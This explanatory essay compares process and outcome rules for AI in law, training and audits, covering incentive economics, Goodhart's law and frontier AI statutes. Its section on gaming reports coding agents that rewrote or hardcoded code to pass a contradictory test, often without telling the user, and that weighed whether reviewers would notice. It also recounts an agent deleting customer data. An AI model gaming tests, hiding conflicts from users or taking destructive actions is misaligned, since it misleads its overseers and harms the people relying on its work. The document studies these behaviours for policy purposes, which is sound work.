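# Process Rules and Outcome Rules for AI in Law, Training and Audits

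## What counts as a rule on building and a rule on behaviour

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) are of two broad kinds: process rules, which cover only how someone does or makes something, and outcome rules, which cover only the results. A building code that sets the depth of a foundation is a process rule, and a duty to compensate the neighbours if a wall falls on them is an outcome rule. Legislatures choose between the two when they regulate developers (the companies that train AI models), developers when they decide what to reward in training, and auditors when they decide what to inspect.

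In April 2026 Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, reported that a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, had wiped out three months of customer data in nine seconds. Crane blamed the coding tool Cursor and the AI model Claude Opus, among others, while many of those who reacted online blamed him, according to Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*. A legislature that wanted fewer such accidents could require developers to follow a written risk procedure before release (process) or make them pay for the lost data (outcome). In training, a developer could reward the agent for each sound step, such as making a backup before a deletion (process), or for finished work that passes its tests (outcome). An auditor could read the training records (process) or watch the agent work on a practice database (outcome).

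*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) makes a slightly different distinction, between process regulation, which limits how developers work, and "substantive" regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. It uses nutrition labels in the food industry as an example of process regulation and ingredient bans as an example of substantive regulation. An ingredient ban is not an outcome rule in the sense used here, because it applies whether or not anyone falls ill.

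### How developers train and release a model

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides AI development into six stages. A developer first collects and cleans a very large body of text, images or other data. In pre-training, the model processes that data while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training refines the model for particular uses. The developer then joins the model to other software (a chat window, filters, tools that let it act on a computer), releases the result, and monitors and updates it in use.

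Reinforcement learning belongs to post-training. The model produces attempts at a task, a person or a program gives each attempt a score, called a reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights so that attempts like the high-scoring ones become more likely. Some methods score attempts in groups. In the version that Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, used, the model makes *G* attempts at the same task and each attempt's reward *R* counts only relative to the group:

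*A*ₖ = *R*ₖ − (*R*₁ + … + *R*_G) / *G*

Suppose four attempts at a programming task pass 5, 4, 4 and 3 tests. The average is 4, so the values of *A* are +1, 0, 0 and −1. Training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like the first and less likely to produce attempts like the last. The calculation doesn't take into account how the first attempt passed its fifth test.

An outcome reward is computed from the final result, while a process reward scores the individual steps and therefore requires some way to judge whether a step is good. Many current models make their steps partly visible by writing a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. For a coding agent, that text might include a plan, a guess about what will pass a test, or a reason for deleting a file.

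### Liability and audits

Tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation, has two main standards. Under negligence, a developer pays for harm that reasonable care would have prevented, while under strict liability it pays for the harm it caused however careful it was. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* illustrates strict liability with a person hit by rubble from nearby blasting or bitten by a neighbour's pet tiger, who can claim compensation even if whoever was responsible took precautions.

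Strict liability is close to a pure outcome rule. Negligence is a hybrid, because a claim arises only after someone suffers harm, but the court then examines how the defendant worked. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) lists what a court would weigh, including expert opinion, industry safety standards and any safety statute that the developer broke. One advocate of negligence defends it in Lawfare on the ground that it directs scrutiny at the people who make AI systems, while product liability and strict liability direct it at the technology.

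An audit can also examine both how an AI system is built and how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit of the most capable ("frontier") AI as rigorous work by outsiders with access to non-public information. The auditors verify specific claims, such as how much computation a training run used, and evaluate the developer's systems and practices against standards. Their access may be black-box, which shows only a model's inputs and outputs, or white-box, which also shows its internal computations.

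### Distribution shift and gaming

Both kinds of rule are vulnerable to distribution shift, a change between the conditions in which someone designed a rule, reward or test and those in which people rely on it. An agent trained on disposable copies of databases, where a deletion does no harm, meets a distribution shift when a customer connects it to live records. Tests have the same problem. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which results before release often overstate how useful a system will be because the tests do not capture the complexity of real tasks. Distribution shift affects paperwork too. The European Union's AI Act requires a developer to document its model for the firms that build on it, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that the developer probably cannot predict how the risks of a bank using the model in Frankfurt will differ from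 those of a bank using it in London.

Gaming means raising the measured quantity without achieving what it was meant to measure, whether intentionally or because training selects for it. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (Ozer and Nti, 2026) gives a clear example using 20 small programming tasks. Each had a specification and five tests, one of which contradicted the specification, so no honest solution could pass all five. In one task, the agent had to write a function that recognises palindromes and ignores case and punctuation, but one test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". The agent's instructions were to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but they also stated that acceptance required all tests to pass.

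OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote its code to satisfy the bad test in 103 of 120 episodes. Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash did so in all 120 and never clearly explained the conflict to the user. In one episode, it added a line that returned the expected answer for the test's exact input. Two Claude models never cheated in 240 episodes and reported the contradiction in 238 of them. So on identical tasks, the number of tests passed was a good guide to correct code for some models and a poor one for others.

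AI researchers call this reward hacking. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) lists other forms, such as tampering with the timer that measures a program's speed. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats all reward hacking as an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Process rules can be gamed too. A company can write a risk procedure that nobody follows, and Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a checkbox exercise.

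### The three settings side by side

| | Law | Training | Audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the rule | Legislatures, regulators and courts | The developer | The auditor, working from a law, an industry standard or the developer's own policy |
| Who or what faces judgement | The developer | The model's attempts at tasks | The developer, its systems, or both |
| What a process rule observes | Risk procedures, documents, precautions | The separate steps of an attempt | Training and governance records, staff interviews, the model's internals |
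| What an outcome rule observes | Harm to people or property | The final answer, or the tests it passes | The model's behaviour on test tasks |
| When the judgement comes | Before release for procedures; after harm for damages | After each attempt, throughout training | Before release, and again at intervals or after major changes |
| The sanction | Fines, damages and, in grave cases, criminal penalties | A change in the weights that makes low-scoring behaviour less likely | An adverse finding, on which customers, insurers or regulators may act |

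Law, training and audits differ most in speed and force. A tort claim can take years or even decades to reach final judgment, as van der Merwe and colleagues note, whereas a model in training receives a score for every attempt. An audit finding matters only if someone with money or legal power acts on it.

### Rules inside rules

The columns of the table are connected, because the law governs the developer and the developer governs the model. For example, the EU AI Act's *Annex XI* requires the technical documentation of a general-purpose model to include the training methods, the key design choices with their rationale, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". A developer that rewards its coding agent only for passing tests applies an outcome rule to the agent. Documenting that reward falls under a process rule, because the reward is part of how the developer builds AI.

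The choice of reward could matter in court too. According to *Operational Agency* (2026), the training constraints a developer chose are concrete evidence of whether it took reasonable care. After an accident like the one at PocketOS, a claimant might ask why the developer rewarded finished jobs but never penalised a deletion without a backup.

"Process-based" describes a rule at only one level, such as law or training. A law can regulate process while every developer under it trains by outcomes, and a strict liability law, which bases liability only on harm, might lead developers to reward careful steps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares a flawed reward to an incomplete contract, one that leaves out part of what the principal (the party giving the task) wanted from the agent who carries it out. AI involves two such relationships, one between the public and the developer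 and one between the developer and the model, and a gap in either can lead to harm. For example, a model may game its reward even if the developer has documented that reward fully and accurately.

### Tests before release

A test that a model takes before release doesn't fit neatly into either kind. Unlike a risk procedure, it measures what the model does, but it doesn't show actual harm, which a damages claim requires. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) counts such tests as outcome-based. It criticises current AI standards for being almost all process-based and proposes standards for what a system "must demonstrably be able to do" before deployment. Regulators would first set a numerical tolerance, δ, through public deliberation, much as aviation experts agreed on 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. No major jurisdiction had set such a figure for AI when the proposal appeared in April 2026.

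How to classify a testing requirement depends on what the law demands. A duty to run tests and report them is a process rule, because a developer complies even if the results are bad. The EU AI Act's documentation rules for models that pose systemic risk are of this type, since they require a detailed description of the evaluation strategies and their results. A duty to score above a threshold is a rule on behaviour and is much closer to an outcome rule. It still relies on the test resembling real use, so under distribution shift a system can pass and still be unsafe. A pass can also go out of date because developers keep changing their systems. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks.

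### Deterrence and selection

The comparison between law and training is limited because they change behaviour in different ways. Legal sanctions work largely through deterrence, which requires someone who knows about the penalty and plans around it. Suppose a precaution costs $2 million, and leaving it out carries a 1% chance of a $100 million judgment. The expected penalty is $1 million, so a firm that cares only about money will leave the precaution out. If the chance of being held liable triples to 3%, the expected penalty rises to $3 million and the same firm takes the precaution, perhaps without any court ever hearing a case.

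Reinforcement learning does not require such a planner. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes training as a process that strengthens whatever patterns inside a model lead to rewarded behaviour. Its example is a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, a second model trained to predict what a judge would say. An agent inclined to pass only the correct tests gets less reward than one that also passes the erroneous ones, so training favours the inclination to pass both, whether or not anything in the model amounts to a wish to cheat. A penalty has no effect on this selection if it is never applied to an actual attempt.

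There is some evidence that selection does this in practice. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a comparison of two models from the same family. DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes at a rate of 0.6%, while R1-Zero, a version with further reinforcement learning, did so at 13.9%. The gap is large but comes from a single pair of models.

Liu and colleagues tested the idea on legal rules. They simulated 32 real regulations without the amendments that had later closed known loopholes, and trained a model to score well under them. The model rediscovered 61% of the closed loopholes without being told to look for any. The same model without training, sampled as many times, found 54%, so training added only modestly to what the model could already find.

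Firms and models also differ less sharply than they first seem to. Selection acts on firms too, through the market. Brundage and colleagues note that, without audits, careful developers bear higher costs than careless ones who can make similar safety claims. A model can cheat without intending to, but it may still register what it is doing. Ozer and Nti studied 467 episodes in which agents cheated, and found that in 454 of them the agents recognised in their reasoning that the test conflicted with the specification. In 163, they considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* acknowledges that the selection account leaves out the effect of a model's own reflection, and adds that near-identical behaviour in training can lead to very different behaviour in use, depending on what motivated it.

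Ozer and Nti also directly tested something like deterrence by telling some agents that a human auditor would review every file change. The planned analysis of five models found no statistically significant effect after correction for multiple tests, but individual models differed a good deal. GPT-5.6 cheated in 97% of episodes without the notice and 75% with it. Kimi K3, a model added later, went from cheating in 57 of 60 episodes to 26 of 60, while DeepSeek, Qwen and Gemini models hardly responded. A clearer rule reduced cheating far more than the notice did. When the researchers added guidance that the specification takes priority over a contradicting test, and that reporting the conflict is acceptable, no agent cheated in any of 280 further episodes.

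## When it pays to judge methods and when to judge results

Organisation theorists and economists studied the choice between process and outcome rules for decades before AI developers and regulators faced it. Ouchi (1979), in *A Conceptual Framework for the Design of Organizational Control Mechanisms*, argued that it depends on two conditions. A controller, such as a manager or a regulator, can judge methods only if it knows how methods lead to results, and it can judge results only if it can measure them. Ouchi gave an example for each combination:

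| | The controller knows how methods lead to results | The controller doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Results are measurable** | Either kind of rule (the Apollo moon programme) | Outcome rule (a fashion boutique) |
| **Results are hard to measure** | Process rule (a tin-can factory) | Neither (a research laboratory) |

A supervisor in a can factory who sees every machine working properly knows the cans are good without inspecting them. Nobody can write down what makes a good fashion buyer, but a shop can measure each buyer's sales, profit margin and leftover stock. Apollo could be judged by its methods or its results, since engineers could specify every step and see whether the capsule came back. Ouchi thought the process rule was the right choice there, with hundreds of ground controllers watching each step, because a single failure would have been so damaging.

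Process rules can be expensive to run. Ouchi worked with a parts distributor whose purchasing department bought about 100,000 different items a year with 22 employees, while its warehouses needed about 1,400, including some 150 managers. The purchasers asked several manufacturers for a price and didn't have to study how any of them made the part, whereas warehouse foremen had to watch people work. Even so, the purchasers had to follow one strict process rule, never to accept a gift from a supplier. *Organizational Control* (Ouchi and Maguire, 1975), an earlier study of employees at five levels of hierarchy, found that supervising behaviour and measuring output are not substitutes for each other.

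AI falls in different cells of the table depending on the task. A developer with reliable tests for a piece of code is in the boutique's position, because it can measure the result without understanding how the model produced it. A regulator worried about a rare catastrophe has the same reason as Apollo to watch every step, but lacks the engineering knowledge that made watching useful. Its position is closer to that of the research laboratory, where the value of a discovery may not be clear for fifty years. (Whether the regulator or the firm knows more about the risk is also central to Steven Shavell's model of liability.) Ouchi warned that control through imprecise measures tends to reward "a narrow range of maladaptive behavior". His alternative was to select people who already shared the organisation's values and to maintain those values through training and professional custom.

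### Paying for one task out of several

Most jobs have some parts that are easy to measure and others that are not. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from a dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to stop teaching curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills in the tests.

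The model has a principal, who sets the pay, and an agent, who divides effort between two tasks. Only the first task is measurable. If the measurement is exact, the best bonus α for each unit of measured performance is

α = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × (*C*₁₂ / *C*₂₂)

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the value to the principal of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₂ is how much work on one task raises the cost of further work on the other, and *C*₂₂ is how much work on the unmeasured task raises the cost of further work on that task. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ both equal 1. If the tasks don't interfere with each other, the best bonus is 1. If *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is 0.5, the best bonus falls to 0.5, and if it is 1, the principal should pay no bonus, however accurate the measure. If teaching basic skills makes it easier to teach higher ones, *C*₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be higher than 1.

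Holmstrom and Milgrom also explained why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time. In their example, a contractor divides effort between punctuality, which the homeowner can measure, and care, which the homeowner can't. Without any care, the job is worthless. The contractor is willing to put in a certain amount of effort for a fixed fee and doesn't mind how it is divided. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, would lead the contractor to put all of that effort into punctuality, so the best contract has no bonus. This result depends on the contractor being willing to do some careful work without extra pay. In AI training, the counterpart would be good habits that a model has before reinforcement learning and that a narrow reward could wear away.

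A principal who can't measure a task can split the work, giving the easily measured tasks to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another on a fixed wage. The principal can also restrict what else the agent may do, using a process rule in place of the missing measure. A third option is to make the agent bear the long-run consequences. For example, fast-food chains typically pay managers of company-owned restaurants no explicit bonus on sales or profit, while franchisees keep at least 90% of sales. Holmstrom and Milgrom explain the difference by arguing that franchisees own the restaurant's long-term value, so strong incentives to sell don't lead them to neglect it.

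Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, offers a version of Ouchi's solution for the laboratory. In the model, firms do best when they hire managers who care more than the firm does about whatever is poorly measured. The firm can then offer large bonuses for the measured results and rely on the managers' preferences to protect the rest. Chaigneau thinks this may be why some companies committed to environmental and social goals choose chief executives who believe in those goals but barely reward them for meeting the goals.

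### The cost of a distorted measure

A measure can also reward effort that has no value, such as paperwork. Baker (1992), in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, showed that paying for something other than the principal's real objective generally leads to the wrong effort, even when the agent doesn't mind risk. His later work expressed the size of the problem as an angle. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, gives a version with two tasks, and Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give one with any number of tasks.

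Let **a** list the amount of each kind of effort. Let **f** list how much a unit of each kind adds to true value, and **g** how much it adds to the measure. True value is then **f·a** (multiply the lists item by item and add up the results), and the measure is **g·a**. The agent's disutility from effort is ½|**a**|², half the squared length of **a**.

1. The principal pays *b* for each unit of the measure. The agent chooses **a** to maximise *b*(**g·a**) − ½|**a**|², and the best choice is **a** = *b***g**. Effort therefore follows the measure, whatever **f** is.
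2. The surplus, true value minus the cost of effort, is *b*(**f·g**) − ½*b*²|**g**|². It is largest when *b* = (**f·g**)/|**g**|², where it equals (**f·g**)²/(2|**g**|²).
3. If the principal could pay for true value directly, the agent would choose **a** = **f**, and the surplus would be ½|**f**|².
4. Dividing the surplus in step 2 by the ideal in step 3 gives (**f·g**)²/(|**f**|²|**g**|²), which is cos²θ, where θ is the angle between **f** and **g**.

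A measure achieves all of the ideal surplus if it points in the same direction as true value, and none if it is at right angles to it.

Suppose a developer can put effort into care in situations the tests cover, care in situations they don't, and paperwork. Both kinds of care are equally valuable and paperwork is worthless, so **f** = (1, 1, 0). An outcome test detects only the first kind of care, so **g** = (1, 0, 0). A process checklist credits all three activities, so **g** = (1, 1, 1). The test achieves 1/2 of the ideal surplus and the checklist 2/3. The checklist leads the developer to waste some effort on paperwork, but the test gives the developer no reason to take care in untested situations.

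Suppose developers learn to pass off paperwork as care, so the checklist gives paperwork double credit and **g** becomes (1, 1, 2). The checklist's share drops to 1/3, making the test the better measure. Suppose untested situations then become three times as important as tested ones, so **f** = (1, 3, 0). The test's share is now only 0.10, and the checklist's is 0.27. The last column of the table shows the result of using both measures, each with its best weight.

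| | Outcome test | Process checklist | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| Paperwork passes for care | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Untested situations also matter more | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

The ranking of the two rules changes twice, even though neither rule changes. Gaming weakened the checklist because the checklist already gave credit for something worthless. The shift weakened the test more because the test did not measure the kind of care that had become important. A developer could also game the test, such as by memorising the answers, but including that would require a fourth kind of effort in the example.

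These figures are also optimistic, because they assume that the principal resets *b* after every change. If a regulator instead keeps the checklist's original incentive of 2/3 after developers have learned to pass off paperwork, a developer's efforts become (2/3, 2/3, 4/3). These efforts produce a true value of 4/3 at a cost of 4/3, so the surplus is zero.

In every row, using both measures is at least as good as using either alone, though in the last row the test adds almost nothing. Companies seem to combine measures in a similar way. *Performance Measure Properties and Incentives* (2004) examined car dealership managers' contracts, using data on how risky, distorted and open to manipulation each measure was. Firms appeared to tie the main bonus to the best measure available and use others to balance the incentives it created.

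Gibbons points out that the model's cost formula leaves out competition between tasks for the agent's attention, which was the source of the trouble in Holmstrom and Milgrom's model. The principal must know **f** and **g** to set the best incentive, and a regulator of a new technology may know neither. When Kaarbøe and Olsen add risk aversion, which the model leaves out, random noise in the measure lowers the best incentive further. An AI model in training has no wages to weigh against effort, so the cost term is at best a rough stand-in for how hard each behaviour is to learn.

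Whatever the exact formula, a measure can track true value closely and still be a bad thing to reward, because the reward may encourage the wrong actions. In Gibbons's example, a company's earnings and share price rise and fall together with the business cycle, but paying managers for earnings may lead them to neglect the long term. Removing the reward may not protect the measure. Kaarbøe and Olsen note that teachers may teach to a test even when it has no bonus attached, because good scores can lead to a later pay rise or a better class.

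### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law covers several different problems. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguished four:

- **Regressional:** the measure is only partly correlated with the goal. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone.
- **Causal:** the measure and the goal go together because of something else, so raising the measure doesn't help. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which traces how a model's real quality changes as training pushes up its score, uses answer length as an example. Informative answers may be both longer and better, but making an answer longer doesn't make it more informative.
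- **Extremal:** optimisation leads to unusual cases where the correlation no longer holds.
- **Adversarial:** an agent with a different goal manipulates the measure.

Regressional and causal failures can occur even if conditions stay the same and nobody is trying to cheat. In an extremal failure, the optimisation itself causes a distribution shift. Shifts with other causes, such as a customer connecting a coding agent to live records, can also ruin a measure, but they are not Goodhart failures. An adversarial failure needs an opponent who adapts, like Volkswagen, whose diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them.

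A shift in conditions and an opponent also call for different remedies. Testing a system in a wider range of conditions helps against a shift, since the new conditions don't react to the tests. An opponent does react, and may use published tests to prepare, even if they cover a wider range. Keeping the tests secret makes preparation harder, but doesn't help with a situation the tester never thought of.

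It isn't always clear which problem an AI developer has. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* set aside adversarial failures because its models were too weak to manipulate their scores deliberately. It cautioned that its results might not hold for stronger models. By 2026, some of the coding agents that Ozer and Nti studied were considering whether a reviewer would notice their cheating.

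The damage done by optimising a measure depends partly on how large the measure's errors can get. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak form of the law, in which pushing the measure further is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. They proved that which form applies depends on the tail of the error distribution, meaning how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Intuitively, if a few attempts have enormous errors in their favour, a search for the highest score will mostly find those attempts rather than the best ones.

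### Experiments on accountable people

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996), in *Effects of Procedural and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Quality*, compared the two kinds of rule in two experiments. Some participants were accountable for how they reached their judgements and others for how accurate the judgements turned out to be. Only accountability for the procedure improved people's judgement.

Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed this research in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* and found that accountability often fails to make people think harder. People who know what their audience believes tend to shift towards that view, and those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. Careful, self-critical thinking is most likely under fairly narrow conditions. People need to learn that they are accountable before they form an opinion, and they must not know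 the audience's views. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and the process behind a judgement. A company that writes up its safety reasoning after deciding to release a model, for a regulator whose preferences it knows, does not meet the first two conditions.

These findings are about people who expect to explain themselves, so they apply more readily to a developer's staff than to a model in training. Process accountability can also do harm. *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, 2017) describes how judging people by process encourages them to follow standard practice even when it no longer suits the situation, while judging them by outcome encourages them to depart from it even when it works. A process rule is therefore most dangerous where the approved procedure is out of date and the people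 following it are best placed to see that.

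## Laws that set how developers must work

Instead of prescribing a procedure that can go out of date, a law can require firms to write their own procedures and keep them current. In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) named this approach and compared it with two older ones. Technology-based regulation prescribes equipment or steps, such as a particular filter on a chimney. Performance-based regulation sets a result, such as a limit on workers' exposure to a chemical, and leaves the method to the firm. Management-based regulation requires a firm to study its own risks, plan how to control them and, in most versions, carry out the plan. Performance-based regulation is an outcome rule, while the other two are process rules.

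Meat inspection shows why a regulator might choose management-based rules. American inspectors traditionally checked carcasses by sight and smell, which doesn't reveal bacteria. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture issued rules that require meat and poultry firms to chart every stage of production, find the points where they can control contamination, set their own limit at each point and record whether they keep to it. Inspectors can review the plan and the records. The department also applies a performance rule by testing samples for *E. coli* and *Salmonella*. Testing alone would not be enough, because it covers few samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the results arrive.

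Coglianese and Lazer argue that performance rules suit problems where the regulator can easily measure results, and technology rules suit industries where firms work in similar ways and methods change slowly. They consider the case for management-based regulation strongest where neither condition holds, because firms know far more than the regulator about their own risks. Frontier AI, like Ouchi's research laboratory, roughly fits this description, since a regulator can't count catastrophes that haven't happened and training methods change within months.

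The regulator must still be able to tell a good plan from a bad one. Coglianese and Lazer cite a 2002 report by Congress's audit office, which found that meat inspectors typically lacked the expertise to evaluate the plans.

Firms also need a reason to look for risks in the first place. Suppose a firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a study of its operations will reveal a change worth $1 million to it. The study has an expected payoff of $100,000, so the firm will carry it out if it costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the study will reveal a change that benefits only the public, and that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million on it. The expected payoff becomes

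0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

and the firm is better off not looking. If it does look, it has a reason to hide what it finds. Coglianese and Lazer concluded that regulators usually need to require both the planning and the action that follows. For AI, this means that a duty to fix dangerous capabilities could discourage testing unless the law requires the tests too.

### Plans to reduce toxic chemicals

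The best-measured example of management-based regulation comes from 14 American states that adopted planning laws for toxic chemicals. Massachusetts passed its law in 1989, after a cluster of childhood leukaemia cases in Woburn that many residents blamed on contamination. Coglianese and Nash (2006), in *Management-Based Strategies*, describe how industry negotiated the law with campaigners to avoid outright bans on chemicals. Firms must analyse how they use toxic chemicals, write a plan to use less and have a state-authorised planner certify it, but they don't have to carry out the plan.

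Bennear (2007), in *Are management-based regulations effective?*, used differences between states to test whether planning laws work, with data on just over 31,000 manufacturing plants. Plants under these laws cut their toxic releases by more than other plants did, and were more likely to change their production to create less pollution. Their cut in releases was nearly 60,000 pounds (27 tonnes) larger than that of similar plants, according to Coglianese and Nash in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*.

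Some of the apparent progress under these laws may come from the reporting rules. A plant that uses less than a certain amount of a chemical doesn't have to report it, so its releases disappear from the data when its use falls just below the cut-off. Stavins and Miller, in *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*, estimated that this could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts. Their estimate covers only one state and doesn't overturn Bennear's comparison, but releases may have fallen less than the reports show.

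Results elsewhere are mixed. In a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities, those whose customers required an environmental management system reported more progress on energy use, recycling and spills, but not on other measures. British sites with such systems kept better records and trained their workers more than similar sites without them, but had no fewer accidents or enforcement actions. The British result is more worrying for AI, because frontier AI laws are mainly meant to prevent accidents and misuse on a very large scale. Other industries offer only limited guidance, though. The National Academies' *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* describes claims about the merits of each type of regulation as "too often anecdotal".

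### Duties under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires the developer of any general-purpose model to keep technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

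A code of practice, published in July 2025, fills in the details. Signing it is voluntary, and Meta declined, but a developer that doesn't follow the code must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. For a developer that does follow it, the main steps are:

1. Notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it.
2. Write a safety and security framework that explains how the company will assess risks and what level of risk it will accept.
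3. Identify the model's risks, which must include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control.
4. Test the model, including with adversarial tests that try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and in most cases bring in independent evaluators.
5. Compare the results with the framework's criteria, and go ahead only if the risks are acceptable.
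6. Add safeguards against misuse and protect the model's weights from theft.
7. Send the Commission's AI Office a report on the model before release, and update it when the risks change materially.
8. Report serious incidents, within two days for a major disruption of critical infrastructure and within longer periods for other kinds of harm.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. The EU has postponed the Act's separate rules for "high-risk" uses of AI from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as screening job applicants, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as toys.

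### Duties in California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Most of its duties apply only to "large" developers, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

1. Publish a framework explaining how it defines dangerous capabilities, limits catastrophic risks, secures unreleased weights and uses outside evaluators.
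2. Follow that framework, review it every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.
3. Publish a report with each new frontier model that summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk and their results.
4. Send the state regular summaries of the risks from models that the company uses internally.
5. Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

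A catastrophic risk is one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. For example, theft of a model's weights counts only if it leads to death or injury, and the reporting duty did not cover a breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on condition that the legislature amend it. The amended law closely follows California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and creates an oversight office within the state's Department of Financial Services. Illinois also has a frontier safety law,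 SB 315.

| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Main threshold** | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations; most duties also require revenue above $500 million | As in California |
| **Method** | Write and follow a framework; reduce risks; protect weights | Write and follow a framework | Write and follow a framework |
| **Disclosure** | Mostly to the AI Office, with a public summary of training data | Framework and model reports to the public; incidents and internal risks to the state | As in California, with faster incident reports |
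| **Tested behaviour** | Must test; under the code, results must meet the developer's own criteria | Must publish a summary of its assessments; no required result | As in California |
| **Maximum fine** | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three laws are mainly management-based. They don't require a particular training method, as a technology rule would, or limit how dangerous a model's behaviour may be, as a performance rule would. The EU code comes closest to a performance rule in step 5, where a bad test result can stop a release. But the developer decides what counts as a bad result, subject to the AI Office's scrutiny.

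### Computation as a stand-in for danger

A computation threshold is a process measure, since it depends on how a developer made a model and not on what the model can do. Its great advantage is that a developer can calculate it before training begins. A common approximation for language models is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *C* is the number of operations, *N* the number of weights and *D* the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per weight to make a prediction and four more to work out how the weights should change. A model with 400 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, needs about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. It would be above the EU threshold but below the American one.

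When legislators chose these figures, the models that took the most computation to train were generally the most capable. Three developments have weakened that connection.

The first is reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. According to DeepSeek's technical report, its V3 model uses 37 billion weights for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, a third of the EU threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then used reinforcement learning to turn V3 into R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 on several mathematics and coding tests in January 2025. California's law and the Commission's guidelines count the computation used in reinforcement learning, but they count every operation equally, even though some kinds of training add much more ability per operation than others.

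Computation at the time of use doesn't count toward the training total. A developer can improve a model's answers by letting it write a longer chain of thought, or by having it make 100 attempts and choosing the best. The second method uses about 100 times as much computation as a single attempt. Customers may also run a model for much longer than the developer did in its tests, so the model could be more capable in use than its safety report suggests.

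Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, lets a developer pass on abilities that took far more computation to create. The Commission's guidelines count the computation used to generate those outputs, but that may be a tiny fraction of what it took to train the stronger model. New York's original bill addressed this more directly by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the computation cost more than $5 million.

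These changes are a distribution shift, and they would weaken the threshold even if no developer tried to avoid it. A developer could also avoid it deliberately by staying just below it, as some Massachusetts plants may have done with the reporting cut-offs. The threshold can also wrongly cover a model that took a great deal of computation but is not dangerous.

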